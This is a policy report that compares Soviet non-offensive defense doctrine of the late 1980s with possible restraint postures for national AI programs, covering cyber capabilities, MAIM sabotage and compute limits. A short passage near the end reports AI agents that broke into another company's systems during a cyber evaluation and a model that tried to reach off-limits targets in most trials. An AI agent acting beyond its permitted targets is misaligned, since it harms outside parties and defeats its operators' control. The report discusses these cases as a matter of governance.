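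Several Soviet analysts at the seminar doubted that mobilization beyond the first few weeks mattered, because they thought neither side would start a war it could not win quickly. Forsberg answered that many people in the West feared the Warsaw Pact would mobilize faster in the first 50 days. The Manchurian campaign supports her concern, although for a different reason. The Soviets needed only about a week of fighting to achieve most of their objectives, but they had spent almost three months preparing beforehand.

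## Did Soviet forces ever move down the ladder?

Soviet forces moved part of the way down the ladder. By 1988 senior officers were saying in public that a war would open with a Soviet defense, which fits the second variant rather than the first. From 1989 the army also began to give up some of the tanks and river-crossing units needed for a deep advance, as the third variant requires. No senior officer seems to have supported the fourth. The Warsaw Pact broke up in 1991, before it was clear how far the change would go.

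### What the generals accepted

As late as 1983, General I. G. Zavyalov wrote in *Military Thought*, the General Staff's journal, that "only the offense can deliver final victory in war". Kipp found that even the officers who wanted more study of strategic defense did not dispute this. General Turchenko, for example, was urging prudence when he reminded readers in 1982 how the army had suffered in 1941 for neglecting defense. He thought it hubris to assume that the army could always attack everywhere. Until about 1984, Soviet officers treated strategic defense as a temporary measure, useful mainly in sectors where they were short of troops.

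Dmitry Yazov gave defense a larger role. In February 1987 he described in *Military Thought* how a deep defense could hold at the start of a war and prepare the way for a counteroffensive. He became Minister of Defense on 30 May, the day after the Warsaw Pact declared its doctrine defensive. In *Pravda* on 27 July, as Bellamy and Lahnstein translate him, he wrote that this declaration "certainly does not mean that our actions would possess a passive character". In a book published the same year he called it "impossible to destroy an aggressor by defense alone". He did not say where the counteroffensive would stop, and Kipp understood it to mean an advance deep into enemy territory. Yazov's position is therefore the second variant.

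Yazov's argument works well against the fourth variant but less well against the third, because a government has to pursue the aggressor's army across the border only if it wants to destroy all of it. He could have replied that a beaten enemy can regroup behind the border and attack again, as the Kwantung Army was preparing to do in 1939 when Tokyo stopped it.

Marshal Akhromeyev, the Chief of the General Staff, sounded more accommodating. He told an American audience on 11 July 1988 that Soviet plans for answering an attack had until recently included both defensive and offensive operations. Because of Western concerns, he said, the forces would now "initially be engaged in retaliatory defensive operations". The word "initially" implies that something else would follow. He was describing the second variant if that was a counteroffensive into enemy territory, or the third if the counteroffensive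 would stop at the border.

Two months earlier, General Vladimir Lobov, a deputy chief of the General Staff, had published an article on the mistakes of 1941, which Glantz quotes. Lobov complained that the planners had never considered a prolonged strategic defense, had formed no groups of forces for one, and had done too little work on how to switch to a counteroffensive. An army that corrected these faults would have had something like the Kursk posture.

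The officers had changed their minds about how a war should begin, a significant shift for an army trained to attack in the first days. Their views on how a war should end had changed much less.

### Defense by long-range fire

In December 1988, General G. I. Salmanov described in *Military Thought* a defense in which Soviet forces would answer an attack with "an immediate and crushing retaliatory massed fire strike" to weaken the enemy before he could bring his second wave into battle. Salmanov wanted officers to study how to win superiority in fire and in the air from the start.

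Kipp likened this plan to the battle of Kursk. In 1943 Soviet guns had shelled the German troops as they waited to attack, but could reach only those close to the front. By the 1980s Soviet officers were writing about "reconnaissance-strike complexes", which would connect sensors to long-range precision weapons to find and hit targets almost at once. Some thought these could be as destructive as small nuclear weapons. Kipp wrote that a defender with such complexes could strike a supposed attacker first, throughout the depth of his forces, and begin the counteroffensive almost immediately.

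Salmanov's plan is hard to place among the four variants because his ground troops would defend first, as in the second variant, while his missiles and aircraft would attack targets on enemy territory within hours, as in the first.

Salmanov had a defensive reason for wanting a strong opening defense, since an enemy who saw no prospect of a quick victory might not attack. But a NATO commander who saw Soviet missile units getting ready would not have known whether they were waiting for an attack or about to make one. NATO's plan to strike the second wave of Soviet troops created the same problem for the Soviets. Such weapons also make surprise more damaging, which narrows the range of counteroffensive forces that would be stable in the earlier worked example.

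The Soviet Union was giving up some missiles at the time. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *JPRS Report* (1988) describes a Soviet unit in Czechoslovakia that began loading its launchers onto trains in February 1988, before either side had ratified the treaty that required it. The unit had 39 missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 km. The treaty did not cover missiles with shorter ranges, and Kipp put the Warsaw Pact's advantage in launchers for these at 11.8 to 1.

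### Hines and Mahoney's three criteria

The most systematic attempt to judge the new Soviet thinking was *Defense and Counteroffensive Under the New Soviet Military Doctrine* (Hines and Mahoney, 1991). It was published by RAND, an American research organization that works largely for the US government, and covered how Soviet concepts for a conventional war in Europe changed between 1987 and 1989. Hines and Mahoney prepared it for the US Under Secretary of Defense for Policy. Their main source was the journal *Military Thought*, where Soviet officers wrote for one another. Its articles are better evidence of what the officers believed than a speech to Americans, but they cannot show where Soviet tanks were deployed.

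Hines and Mahoney assessed the new concepts by three criteria to determine whether, and how far, the emerging strategy for the first period of a war was unambiguously defensive.

The first was the role of reserves and second echelons. In Soviet usage, a second echelon follows the leading troops with a task assigned in advance, while a reserve waits for the commander to decide where to use it. Either can block a breakthrough. If the second echelon is a full tank army whose assigned task is to attack once the enemy stalls, the defense in front of it is the opening stage of an offensive. The Steppe Front at Kursk could both block a breakthrough and attack.

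The second criterion was the use of fire, meaning artillery, missiles and air strikes. Shelling troops as they cross a minefield helps a defender hold his ground and doesn't threaten an opponent who stays on his own territory. Salmanov's strike on forces that have not yet reached the front is much more ambiguous.

The third was the balance between positional defense, like the fortified belts at Kursk, and maneuver defense, which lets the enemy advance and uses mobile armored units to hit him while he is moving. Positional defense reassures a neighbor more because trenches cannot move, but it holds up badly once an attacker breaks through. An army that wants to be safe against a breakthrough will therefore tend to choose maneuver defense, which worries its neighbor more.

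Articles that Kipp quotes from *Military Thought* show why the criteria were needed. In February 1986 two officers, I. F. Rachok and V. M. Tolmachev, wrote that modern defense had taken on a "defensive-offensive character". In their account, the defender would hold important lines stubbornly and fill the whole depth of his position with anti-tank weapons and mines. He would also launch powerful counterstrikes and send raiding detachments into the attacker's rear. The mines are clearly defensive, but the raids and counterstrikes need forces that could also lead an invasion. Turchenko had relied on engineers and mobile minelaying to stop a breakthrough, an approach that is much easier to reconcile with a defensive posture.

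Hines and Mahoney emphasized the "indeterminacy and vagueness" of what Soviet theorists were writing about the counteroffensive. An officer who described the opening defense in detail but left the counteroffensive vague could have been writing about either the second variant or the third.

The vagueness may have been deliberate, since a government that planned to advance to the Rhine was unlikely to announce it while promising to be defensive. Or the General Staff may not have decided yet. Hines and Mahoney paid close attention to the link between political pressures and the General Staff's deliberations, and the politicians' wishes were changing quickly at the time. An officer who committed to a limit in 1988 might have found it obsolete a year later. An outside observer had no reliable way to choose between these explanations.

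### Why Khalkhin Gol replaced Kursk

While the plans for a counteroffensive stayed vague, the historical example changed. By 1990, Glantz, Bellamy and Lahnstein had all noticed that Soviet analysts now preferred Khalkhin Gol to Kursk. The analysts took this example from an existing set. Kipp reports that Kokoshin and Larionov's June 1988 article used Kursk, Khalkhin Gol and Korea to illustrate the second and third variants.

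Bellamy and Lahnstein give one specific piece of evidence for the change. A member of the Soviet delegation suggested the third variant in December 1989 at the Edinburgh Conversations, informal yearly talks among American, British and Soviet scholars and diplomats. A delegate at an unofficial meeting could not commit the Soviet army to it, and Bellamy and Lahnstein do not say what their other indications were.

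Soviet military historians had not always given the battle so much attention. Bellamy and Lahnstein were surprised to find that a Soviet history of military art published in 1986 did not cover it at all. A 1984 film about Zhukov did stress its importance, but the sudden interest in it as a model of defense was new and followed the change in official doctrine.

Kursk had become an awkward example because of the planned counteroffensives Glantz stressed, while Khalkhin Gol had ended at the border. Khalkhin Gol also suited the officers because they could cite Zhukov's encirclement there without accepting the passive defense Yazov had rejected. Bellamy and Lahnstein thought the battle put Yazov's warning in perspective, and recalled an old saying that "there is nothing quite as dangerous as a Russian on the defensive".

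Soviet officers who cited Khalkhin Gol were still making a concession, if only in words, by accepting that a counteroffensive should stop at the border. Yazov had not accepted this in 1987. Whether the army was losing the means to cross the border depended on the cuts Gorbachev had announced a year before the Edinburgh meeting.

### The cuts of December 1988

Gorbachev announced the cuts at the United Nations on 7 December 1988. The Soviet armed forces would shrink by 500,000 men, around a tenth of their strength, within two years. Between the Atlantic and the Urals they would give up 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft. By 1991 they would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. Total Soviet forces in those three countries would fall by 50,000 men and 5,000 tanks.

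A Soviet tank division had a little over 300 tanks, so the six divisions account for only about 2,000 of the 5,000. The other 3,000 had to come mostly from the divisions that stayed, which Gorbachev said would lose many of their tanks and take on a clearly defensive structure. The cut removed roughly half the Soviet tanks in the three countries but only about a tenth of the men, so it changed the mix of forces as well as their size.

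Gorbachev also promised to withdraw air assault troops and the units that carried tanks across rivers under fire. This part of the announcement came closest to the third variant, because the Soviet army would have needed the crossing units repeatedly to advance through West Germany but had little need for them if it stayed on its own side of a river.

The cuts left the Warsaw Pact with more tanks than NATO. By the Pact's own count, published in January 1989, it had 59,470 tanks in Europe and NATO had 30,690. After the cut of 10,000 tanks that Gorbachev offered, the Pact would still have had 1.6 tanks for every NATO tank, before any cuts by its other members. The gap was larger in NATO's counts.

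The two alliances settled the remaining difference in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in Paris on 19 November 1990. It limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals, with matching limits on artillery, other armored vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Before the signing, the Soviet army moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply, as specialists at the Moscow seminar had worried it might.

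### Which variant did the forces resemble?

In April 1990 Kipp described a Soviet force that would have changed NATO's view of the threat. It would be a covering army, built for a long deliberate defense at the start of a war but unable to launch a surprise offensive with tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft together. He thought that equal but lower force levels would not be enough unless the army also changed how it planned to fight. A covering army of this kind would have matched the third or the fourth variant, depending on how much of its ability to counterattack it kept.

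Soviet forces in 1989 fit the second variant best. They had the new plans for an opening defense, but they also had tank divisions in East Germany and large stocks of supplies. Gorbachev's announcement did not mention fuel or ammunition. By late 1990 the divisions had fewer tanks and less ability to cross rivers, which gave them some features of the third variant. They never fully fit it, because nobody had set a limit on the counteroffensive and much of the withdrawn equipment still existed.

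Kipp also wanted evidence beyond weapon counts. Soviet staffs used mathematical models to calculate how much strength they needed for a breakthrough, and he proposed that the two sides discuss those models openly and use them to look for stable arrangements. Such a discussion might have revealed whether the remaining tank divisions were strong enough to win by surprise. Without it, Western analysts had to infer the forces' purpose from their equipment.

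By this time political events were forcing Soviet troops to withdraw faster than any change in doctrine could have. In early 1990 the new governments of Czechoslovakia and Hungary obtained agreements for all Soviet troops to leave, and the last left in June 1991. Germany reunified in October 1990, which took East Germany out of the Warsaw Pact, and Moscow agreed to withdraw its army from the former East Germany by the end of 1994. The Pact dissolved on 1 July 1991, and the Soviet Union dissolved that December.

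A clean test of the variants would have needed two alliances that stayed in place while one or both changed posture, so that researchers could see whether the other side grew less fearful and whether the arrangement survived a crisis. But NATO's fear of a Soviet attack fell while the Soviet Union was restructuring its army and losing its allies, and while its economy was failing. Any of these could explain the change. A Soviet army behind its own frontier, with an independent Poland in front of it, would have threatened West Germany less even if its officers had still believed in the offensive.

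The timing of the cuts gives some reason to take them seriously. Gorbachev announced them eleven months before the Berlin Wall opened, when the Pact still looked permanent, and Kipp called them one of the key steps toward a less threatening relationship. They show that a strong alliance can begin to reduce its attacking forces without waiting for a treaty, but not that the Pact would have continued down to the fourth variant or that NATO would have followed.

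### What Kokoshin and Larionov did next

Kokoshin kept explaining the proposal, in the 1989 booklet with Larionov and two colleagues and in his testimony to Congress that March. He also looked for support in older Soviet thought. In 1988 he published an article on Alexander Svechin, a former tsarist officer who taught strategy to the Red Army in the 1920s, and in February 1990 he published another with General Lobov. RAND's Sally Stoecker studied this revival in *Historical Roots of Contemporary Debates on Soviet Military Doctrine and Defense* (1991).

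Svechin had argued that a country with an undeveloped economy should plan for a war of attrition, in which it could give up territory to gain time. He considered offense and defense equally important. Many Red Army commanders preferred attack and disliked his ideas, and he fell from favor as Stalin rose to power. Stoecker also found that the weekly *Voennyi vestnik* published as many articles on defensive operations as on offensive ones in the early and middle 1920s. The preference for attack therefore arose after the Red Army was founded, which helped Kokoshin answer anyone who called defense a foreign idea.

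Stoecker doubted that Svechin's work had much direct relevance to the Soviet Union of 1990, after so many changes in technology and politics. She thought reviving it might legitimize the new emphasis on defense and bring some open debate back to the armed forces. Svechin's work also doesn't help much in choosing among the variants, because a country that trades territory for time can then either stop at its border or go on to the enemy's capital.

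Lobov's part in the second article suggests that Kokoshin had found common ground with at least one senior general, though on the ideas of the 1920s rather than on the fourth variant. Lobov became Chief of the General Staff in August 1991 and held the post for a few months. In 1992 Kokoshin, Larionov, Lobov and Kipp all wrote introductory essays for an English translation of Svechin's *Strategy*. That April, Kokoshin became a first deputy minister of defense in the new Russian government. By then the Warsaw Pact, one of the two alliances in his variants, no longer existed.

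## What would count as attack and defense in a national AI program?

Kokoshin and Larionov could rank their four variants by how far each army was able to attack, because an attack clearly meant troops crossing a border and taking land. A national AI program has no equally obvious equivalent. A government might fear that a rival will use AI against it (most likely in cyber operations), build a lead too large to counter, or disable the government's own AI program. A defense against one of these threats can look like preparation for another.

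In each case, it matters whether an outsider can tell attack from defense. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the severity of a security dilemma depends on this and on whether attack or defense has the advantage. *Coercive Cooperation*, an essay on great-power rivalry and advanced AI, applies his framework. The most dangerous case is when attack has the advantage and offensive and defensive weapons look alike.

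### Using AI against another state

*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines offensive applications as AI systems "designed or utilized" to conduct attacks, exploit vulnerabilities or disrupt societies. Defensive applications detect, protect against or respond to threats. A fraud detector is easy to classify as defensive, but a general model that finds flaws in software can be either, because the definition covers use as well as design.

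The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how well such models carry out cyberattacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, covers a model from the American company Anthropic. One test was a simulated 32-stage attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. It completed 22 stages on average, while the next best model completed 16. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, which involved an industrial network.

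A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. GPT-5.5, from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, completed the first in 3 of 10. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Both models did much better than that trend.

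The simulated networks were small and had no active defenders, and the model started with access to them. The results are therefore better evidence of growing skill at attack than of how an attack on a well-defended target would go. AISI also expects the same capabilities to help defenders.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) similarly describes models that can both strengthen cyber defenses and enable attacks at unprecedented speed and scale. On 1 September, OpenAI classed its new model Astra at the "Critical" level of its safety framework, the first model it had placed there (*Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding it. In tests, Astra did so against a browser and an operating system.

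OpenAI still planned to release Astra, but it limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. According to Fortune (2026), the group includes the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name those organizations.

Ordinary customers and the testers therefore use the same model under different rules. This resembles the difference between the first and second variants, where an army can keep all its tanks and change only its plans. The rules have some effect. When OpenAI tested Astra with prompts designed to bypass its restrictions, the model refused 91.5 percent of them, up from 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. There are also further protections in case the model doesn't refuse. But the rules limit customers, and a rival government would worry more about the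 US agencies that have full access.

An outsider can check whether the public version refuses a request, but it is much harder to find out whether a government is searching for flaws in its own power grid or in someone else's. A repair is one visible sign of defense. OpenAI wrote that it was reporting two flaws Astra had found to the people who maintain the software, whereas an attacker would prefer to keep them secret. However, a government could report some flaws and save others for later use.

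It is also uncertain whether such models help attack or defense more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that work on defensive AI, such as tools that detect software vulnerabilities, may speed up offensive capabilities and shift the balance between attackers and defenders unpredictably. Suppose two states each have a cyber defense of 100 and an attack of 80, in the same arbitrary units as before, so mutual defensive superiority holds. If a new generation of models adds 15 to defense and 30 to attack, the margin falls from 20 to 5. After a second such generation, defense is 130 and attack is 140, and the condition fails even though both states bought the models partly to protect themselves.

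### Building a lead that rivals cannot answer

The second kind of attack would be an attempt to gain a dominant lead in AI. Some strategists expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and later superintelligence, which would far exceed people at nearly all of it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence could develop weapons fast enough to dominate every rival and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. On this view, a serious bid for such a lead is itself aggression, even without any hostile operation. They think the most plausible route to that lead is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and build ever better successors.

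The obvious defense is to keep up, but an outsider can hardly tell a state that is keeping up from one that is trying to pull ahead, since both build data centers and start larger training runs. Two states can achieve mutual defensive superiority, but if each regards a lead as its margin of safety, one of them must always feel unsafe because they cannot both be ahead.

Whether a lead could be decisive is disputed. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), doubts that AGI would allow a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker could not rehearse the strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, keep its systems off networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional military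 lead therefore could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. This is a strong argument about invasion, but it applies less to countries without nuclear weapons and does not cover economic pressure.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND analyst Michael Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small advances, unevenly across fields. If he is right, no single moment would give one state absolute power. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that leaders act on what they believe about the technology. A government that wrongly expected a rival's lead to be decisive might still strike first.

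*Coercive Cooperation* gives illustrative payoffs for the choice between seeking defensive stability and seeking domination. If both states choose stability, each receives 95. If only one seeks domination, it receives 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek domination, either could win or lose everything. *Coercive Cooperation* argues that rational, informed states with confidence in each other would choose stability. These payoffs alone do not support that conclusion, because a state sure of its rival's restraint would gain 5 by seeking domination.

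Verification, which the essay also recommends, can change the result. Let q be the chance that the rival notices the cheating in time and joins the race, and assume that a race between the two is worth 0 on average. Cheating then yields 100(1 − q), which is less than 95 whenever q is greater than 0.05. With these payoffs, restraint would be the better choice even if inspectors caught only one cheat in ten. Deterring a government that valued domination more highly, or expected to win the race, would take a higher risk of detection.

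Another defense is to prepare to survive a rival's lead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whoever reaches AGI first. Their strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down. Both sides can be resilient at once, whereas they cannot both lead. Resilience would be easier to recognize as defensive if the state building it were not also racing, but Mazarr's version includes continued investment so that the United States does not fall decisively behind.

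### Disabling a rival's program

The third meaning of attack comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name is an analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. Under MAIM, a state that sees a rival making a bid for AI dominance sabotages the project. The sabotage would begin with covert operations and could escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and finally broader hostilities. Expecting this response should deter each government from trying for dominance.

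Hendrycks and Khoja explain in their later defense of MAIM that frontier projects are currently vulnerable because they need huge data centers that would be hard to hide underground, they depend on fragile supply chains, and many laboratories have poor security. MAIM would also include transparency and verification measures, and talks about which developments would provoke sabotage.

Defenses against sabotage include better security, spare capacity and data centers spread over many sites. A rival could reasonably see these as protection for an innocent program or as preparation for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening a program in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation, while Mazarr recommends hardening, dispersal and concealment. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if programs became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the threat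 behind MAIM would depend on missile strikes alone.

In terms of the earlier inequalities, MAIM is the reverse of mutual defensive superiority. If O is now a state's ability to disable a program and D is its ability to protect its own, MAIM requires

O₁ > D₂ and O₂ > D₁.

Both inequalities for defense also failed in the first variant, where the side that struck first could win. MAIM might be somewhat more stable, because destroying a rival's data centers would not destroy its missiles or all its cyber units, so the rival could probably respond in kind. But a state that expected a strike might still want to go first, especially if it thought it could hide its part in the sabotage.

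*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. MIRI wants governments to halt frontier development much earlier, so it does not object to coercion as such. Its main criticism is that MAIM lacks a line that a rival could monitor. AI capabilities advance broadly, and a model can become more capable after its main training ends. A state could also approach the line so gradually that no single advance seemed to justify an attack. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a line, but MIRI thinks this might come too late for a response.

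MIRI also sees a circular problem. States are supposed to threaten sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat.

Its other major objection is that sabotage would probably delay a program without stopping it. After an attack on a model's training, developers can return to an earlier saved copy. MIRI cites Stuxnet, a cyberweapon built to damage centrifuges, and says it probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have hit. In tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's programs, but both kept advancing, though more slowly. MIRI admits that these exercises are a limited sample.

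Hendrycks and Khoja reply to much of this, although the critics they name are different ones. They argue that deterrence can work without a precise line, as it has against cyberattacks on the US power grid. They expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also think delay is useful because it slows a bid for dominance and gives governments time to negotiate.

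Their point about delay is the better reply. The power grid is a weak comparison because a blackout is obvious on the day it happens, while progress inside a laboratory is not. But a determined rival would rebuild after the delay, and the other side would have to attack again.

### When one side's defense is the other's attack

The dispute over MAIM is partly about which act counts as the attack. A RAND critique called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this mistakes self-defense for aggression, because a bid for total dominance is the coercive act. Each claim follows from a different meaning of attack. The table gives this report's own classification of some common measures under all three meanings.

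| Measure | Attack as use against another state | Attack as a bid for a decisive lead | Attack as disabling a rival's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching widely used software for flaws | Attack or defense, depending on use | Neither | Attack or defense, depending on use |
| Starting a larger training run | Neither by itself | Attack, or an effort to keep up | Neither by itself |
| Hardening data centers | Defense | Could protect a bid for a lead | Defense |
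| Sabotaging a rival's data centers | Attack | Defense | Attack |

The first and third meanings rarely conflict, since sabotage of a rival's program is also an operation against another state. A ladder of postures can therefore treat them together, as preparation to damage or break into systems abroad. The second meaning, a lead over a rival, fits less well because a state could become more threatening in this sense without changing anything, if its rival fell behind. Tracking the size of the lead separately would be clearer.

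### Has anyone applied non-offensive defense to AI?

A limited search found no published work that applies the term "non-offensive defense" to national AI programs. The closest match it found is *Coercive Cooperation*, which argues that advanced AI could make it possible to build large defensive forces and to verify that they are defensive. This is close to what Kokoshin and Larionov wanted, but the paper is about military forces that AI would help to design and run, and it does not address what a defensive AI program would look like.

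Mazarr comes closer on the program itself. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI development, and to make their societies and data centers hard to disrupt. If both countries succeeded, they would have mutual defensive superiority in the third sense. But he does not require either side to give up its means of attack, and he wants to preserve an ability to retaliate, so his proposal resembles the second variant more than the fourth.

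### Where the comparison with armies fails

Cyber operations have no border like the one where the third variant stops, and the same software runs in many countries. A permission rule could replace the border, so that a defensive program would work only on systems whose owners had agreed. Security testers already need such permission. Compliance would be harder to observe than a border crossing, but even the border at Khalkhin Gol was disputed, and aircraft on both sides ignored it. One advantage of shared software over trenches is that a published repair also protects the rival.

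Anyone who holds the files of a trained model can copy them far faster than a government could replace a disbanded tank division, so a limit on the number of models would mean little. But each copy still needs chips to run. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) for each attempt at its simulations and found that they would probably have done better with more. A limit on computing power would restrict how many large operations a state could run at once. It would do less to prevent a single operation, since one attempt probably needs only a tiny share of a large data center.

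**Private developers.** The General Staff decided where Soviet tanks went, but a company decided who could use Astra's strongest functions. A government may be unable to promise restraint on behalf of firms it does not control. MIRI adds that a government may not want to restrain them, for fear of losing its chance to win. But governments can regulate firms, and Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that firms could have commercial reasons, such as access to government contracts, to accept common standards. Companies can also be more open than armies. Unlike the Soviet General Staff, which did not publish its plans, OpenAI published its definition of "Critical" and some of its test results.

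**Civilian value.** An alliance that scraps 10,000 tanks loses little that its civilians need. Limits on AI could hold back medicine, industry and research, so governments have far more reason to resist them. Vaynman and Volpe think traditional arms control is poorly suited to AI because civilian and military uses are so closely connected that verification would expose both economic and military secrets. They propose making military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, for example through special hardware or verifiable watermarks, and having leading states and companies enforce the standard as a kind of cartel. This would leave most civilian AI alone. However, a government planning an attack could use an unmarked system.

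Restricting particular functions, as OpenAI tried to do with Astra, is another way to protect civilian value, but it also has drawbacks. OpenAI expected its checks to slow or stop some legitimate work, including the defensive security work it wanted to encourage.

**Systems that act outside their instructions.** Unlike a tank, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, may attack without orders. OpenAI's account of Astra refers to an earlier incident in which AI agents broke into another company's systems during a cyber evaluation. In a later test based on that incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach off-limits targets in 56 percent of trials. Astra never did so in the same tests. That is encouraging, but the result comes from a simulation that OpenAI designed and ran itself. A state whose agents attacked a foreign network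 by mistake might have trouble persuading the victim that nobody had ordered the attack.

The Kwantung Army, which often ignored Tokyo, is a partial military equivalent of poorly controlled AI agents. More importantly, a program's posture does not depend on what its government intends. A program with poorly controlled agents has a more offensive posture than its government may realize, so a description of that posture should include its safeguards as well as its models and chips. Better control of agents would also make a program safer for its owner, so a government has a reason to improve that control even if its rival does nothing in return.

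## Could four AI postures be written down?

A scale of AI postures needs several variables, because an AI program can threaten a rival in more than one way. The four postures below are new to this report, and no government has proposed them. They take from the Soviet variants only the idea of grading postures by what each side could still do to the other.

Two of the variables describe computing power. The permitted run is the largest training run, in FLOP, that a state allows on its territory. The reserve is the largest run the state could finish in 90 days if it redirected every chip it could, including chips normally used to serve customers. A state whose reserve is ten times its permitted run is holding back by choice and could reverse that choice at short notice.

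The other three variables are harder to quantify. Research automation is the share of AI research that AI systems carry out without a person approving each experiment. Cyber access covers who may use a model's strongest offensive functions, and on which systems. Outside inspection is what outsiders can see of the program. Research automation is probably the easiest to fake, because a laboratory's staff could approve hundreds of experiments a day without reading them.

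The list leaves out the size of a state's lead and how well the state controls its own AI agents, though a full description of a posture would need both.

### The four steps

The first step is an open race, in which both states train the most capable models they can as fast as they can. The second is restraint with reserves, the counterpart of Kursk. Each state limits the size of its training runs but keeps everything it would need to scale up quickly if the other broke the limit. The third is parity, where each state can defend itself and catch up if the other cheats, but lacks the means to pull far ahead. The fourth is joint supervision, where neither state is able to carry out a training run above an agreed threshold unless inspectors from both sides are present.

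| Variable | Step 1: open race | Step 2: restraint with reserves | Step 3: parity | Step 4: joint supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted run | No limit | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP outside joint facilities |
| Reserve (largest run possible in 90 days) | Whatever the state can afford | 10²⁸ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Under 10²⁴ FLOP outside joint facilities |
| Research automation | No limit | Up to 50%, with the tools for more kept ready | Up to 10% | None outside joint facilities |
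| Cyber access | Military and intelligence agencies, any target | The same agencies, with a promise not to strike critical infrastructure first | Only on systems whose owners agree | Only on systems whose owners agree, with a log both sides can check |
| Outside inspection | None | Incident hotline, advance notice of large runs, independent evaluators in companies | Regular visits by the other state's inspectors | Permanent joint teams wherever there are more than 16 H100-equivalents |

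The threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP and the limit of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips or their equivalent come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by MIRI's Technical Governance Team. The draft also includes the promise about critical infrastructure and the advance notice of large runs, as early confidence-building measures. The other numbers are illustrative, and the only basis for the research automation percentages is that each must be lower than the one before. A reserve of 10²⁸ FLOP would require about 1.3 million chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second nonstop for the 90 days. A reserve of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP would require about 260,000.

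### From racing to restraint

A state can move from the open race to restraint by issuing rules. It keeps its data centers, chips and researchers, much as an army moving from the first variant to the second could keep its tanks.

Governments have some experience restricting companies. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Those measures limited access to finished models, but a ceiling on training would have to take effect earlier, when the company has gained less from its spending.

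Restraint deters cheating because a state that broke the ceiling could expect its rival to match it within months. This threat is weaker than the one at Kursk, where the Soviet counteroffensives drove back the attacking army, because a rival's surge in training would not remove the cheating state's new model. If even a short lead could be decisive, the prospect of a rival catching up would not deter much. The step therefore depends heavily on noticing a breakout early.

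### From restraint to parity

The permitted run stays the same in this transition, but the reserve falls from ten times the permitted run to twice. A state that cheated could then complete a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, and the other state could match it from its own reserve. Any lead would be small, like the shallow advance across a border that the third variant also could not rule out. No version of this step can entirely rule out such a lead, because a state could use the chips meant for restoring parity to break it instead.

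It is harder to say what should happen to the rest of the chips. Companies need them to run existing models for customers, but the same chips can also help train new models. Scrapping them would waste most of their civilian value. The alternative is hardware that lets a chip run a finished model but prevents it from being used in a large training run. Scher and colleagues want governments to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms of this kind, and parity may have to wait until they exist. Until then, Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need physical access to the chips.

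Parity also depends on each state being able to defend itself against what the other's permitted models can do. Scher and colleagues doubt that defense is enough. They expect AI to produce at least one catastrophically dangerous technology that is too hard to defend against, possibly biological weapons. Even where defense eventually wins, as it might in cybersecurity, they expect a period when AI systems can attack targets before anyone has finished repairing them. A supporter of parity could answer that the states can lower the ceiling if defenses fall behind, but both states would have to notice in time.

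### From parity to joint supervision

The last transition changes who controls the chips. In the MIRI draft, owners keep their chips and may still use them for permitted work, but any set of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility. A state that wanted to regain its independence would have to openly seize those facilities from the inspectors.

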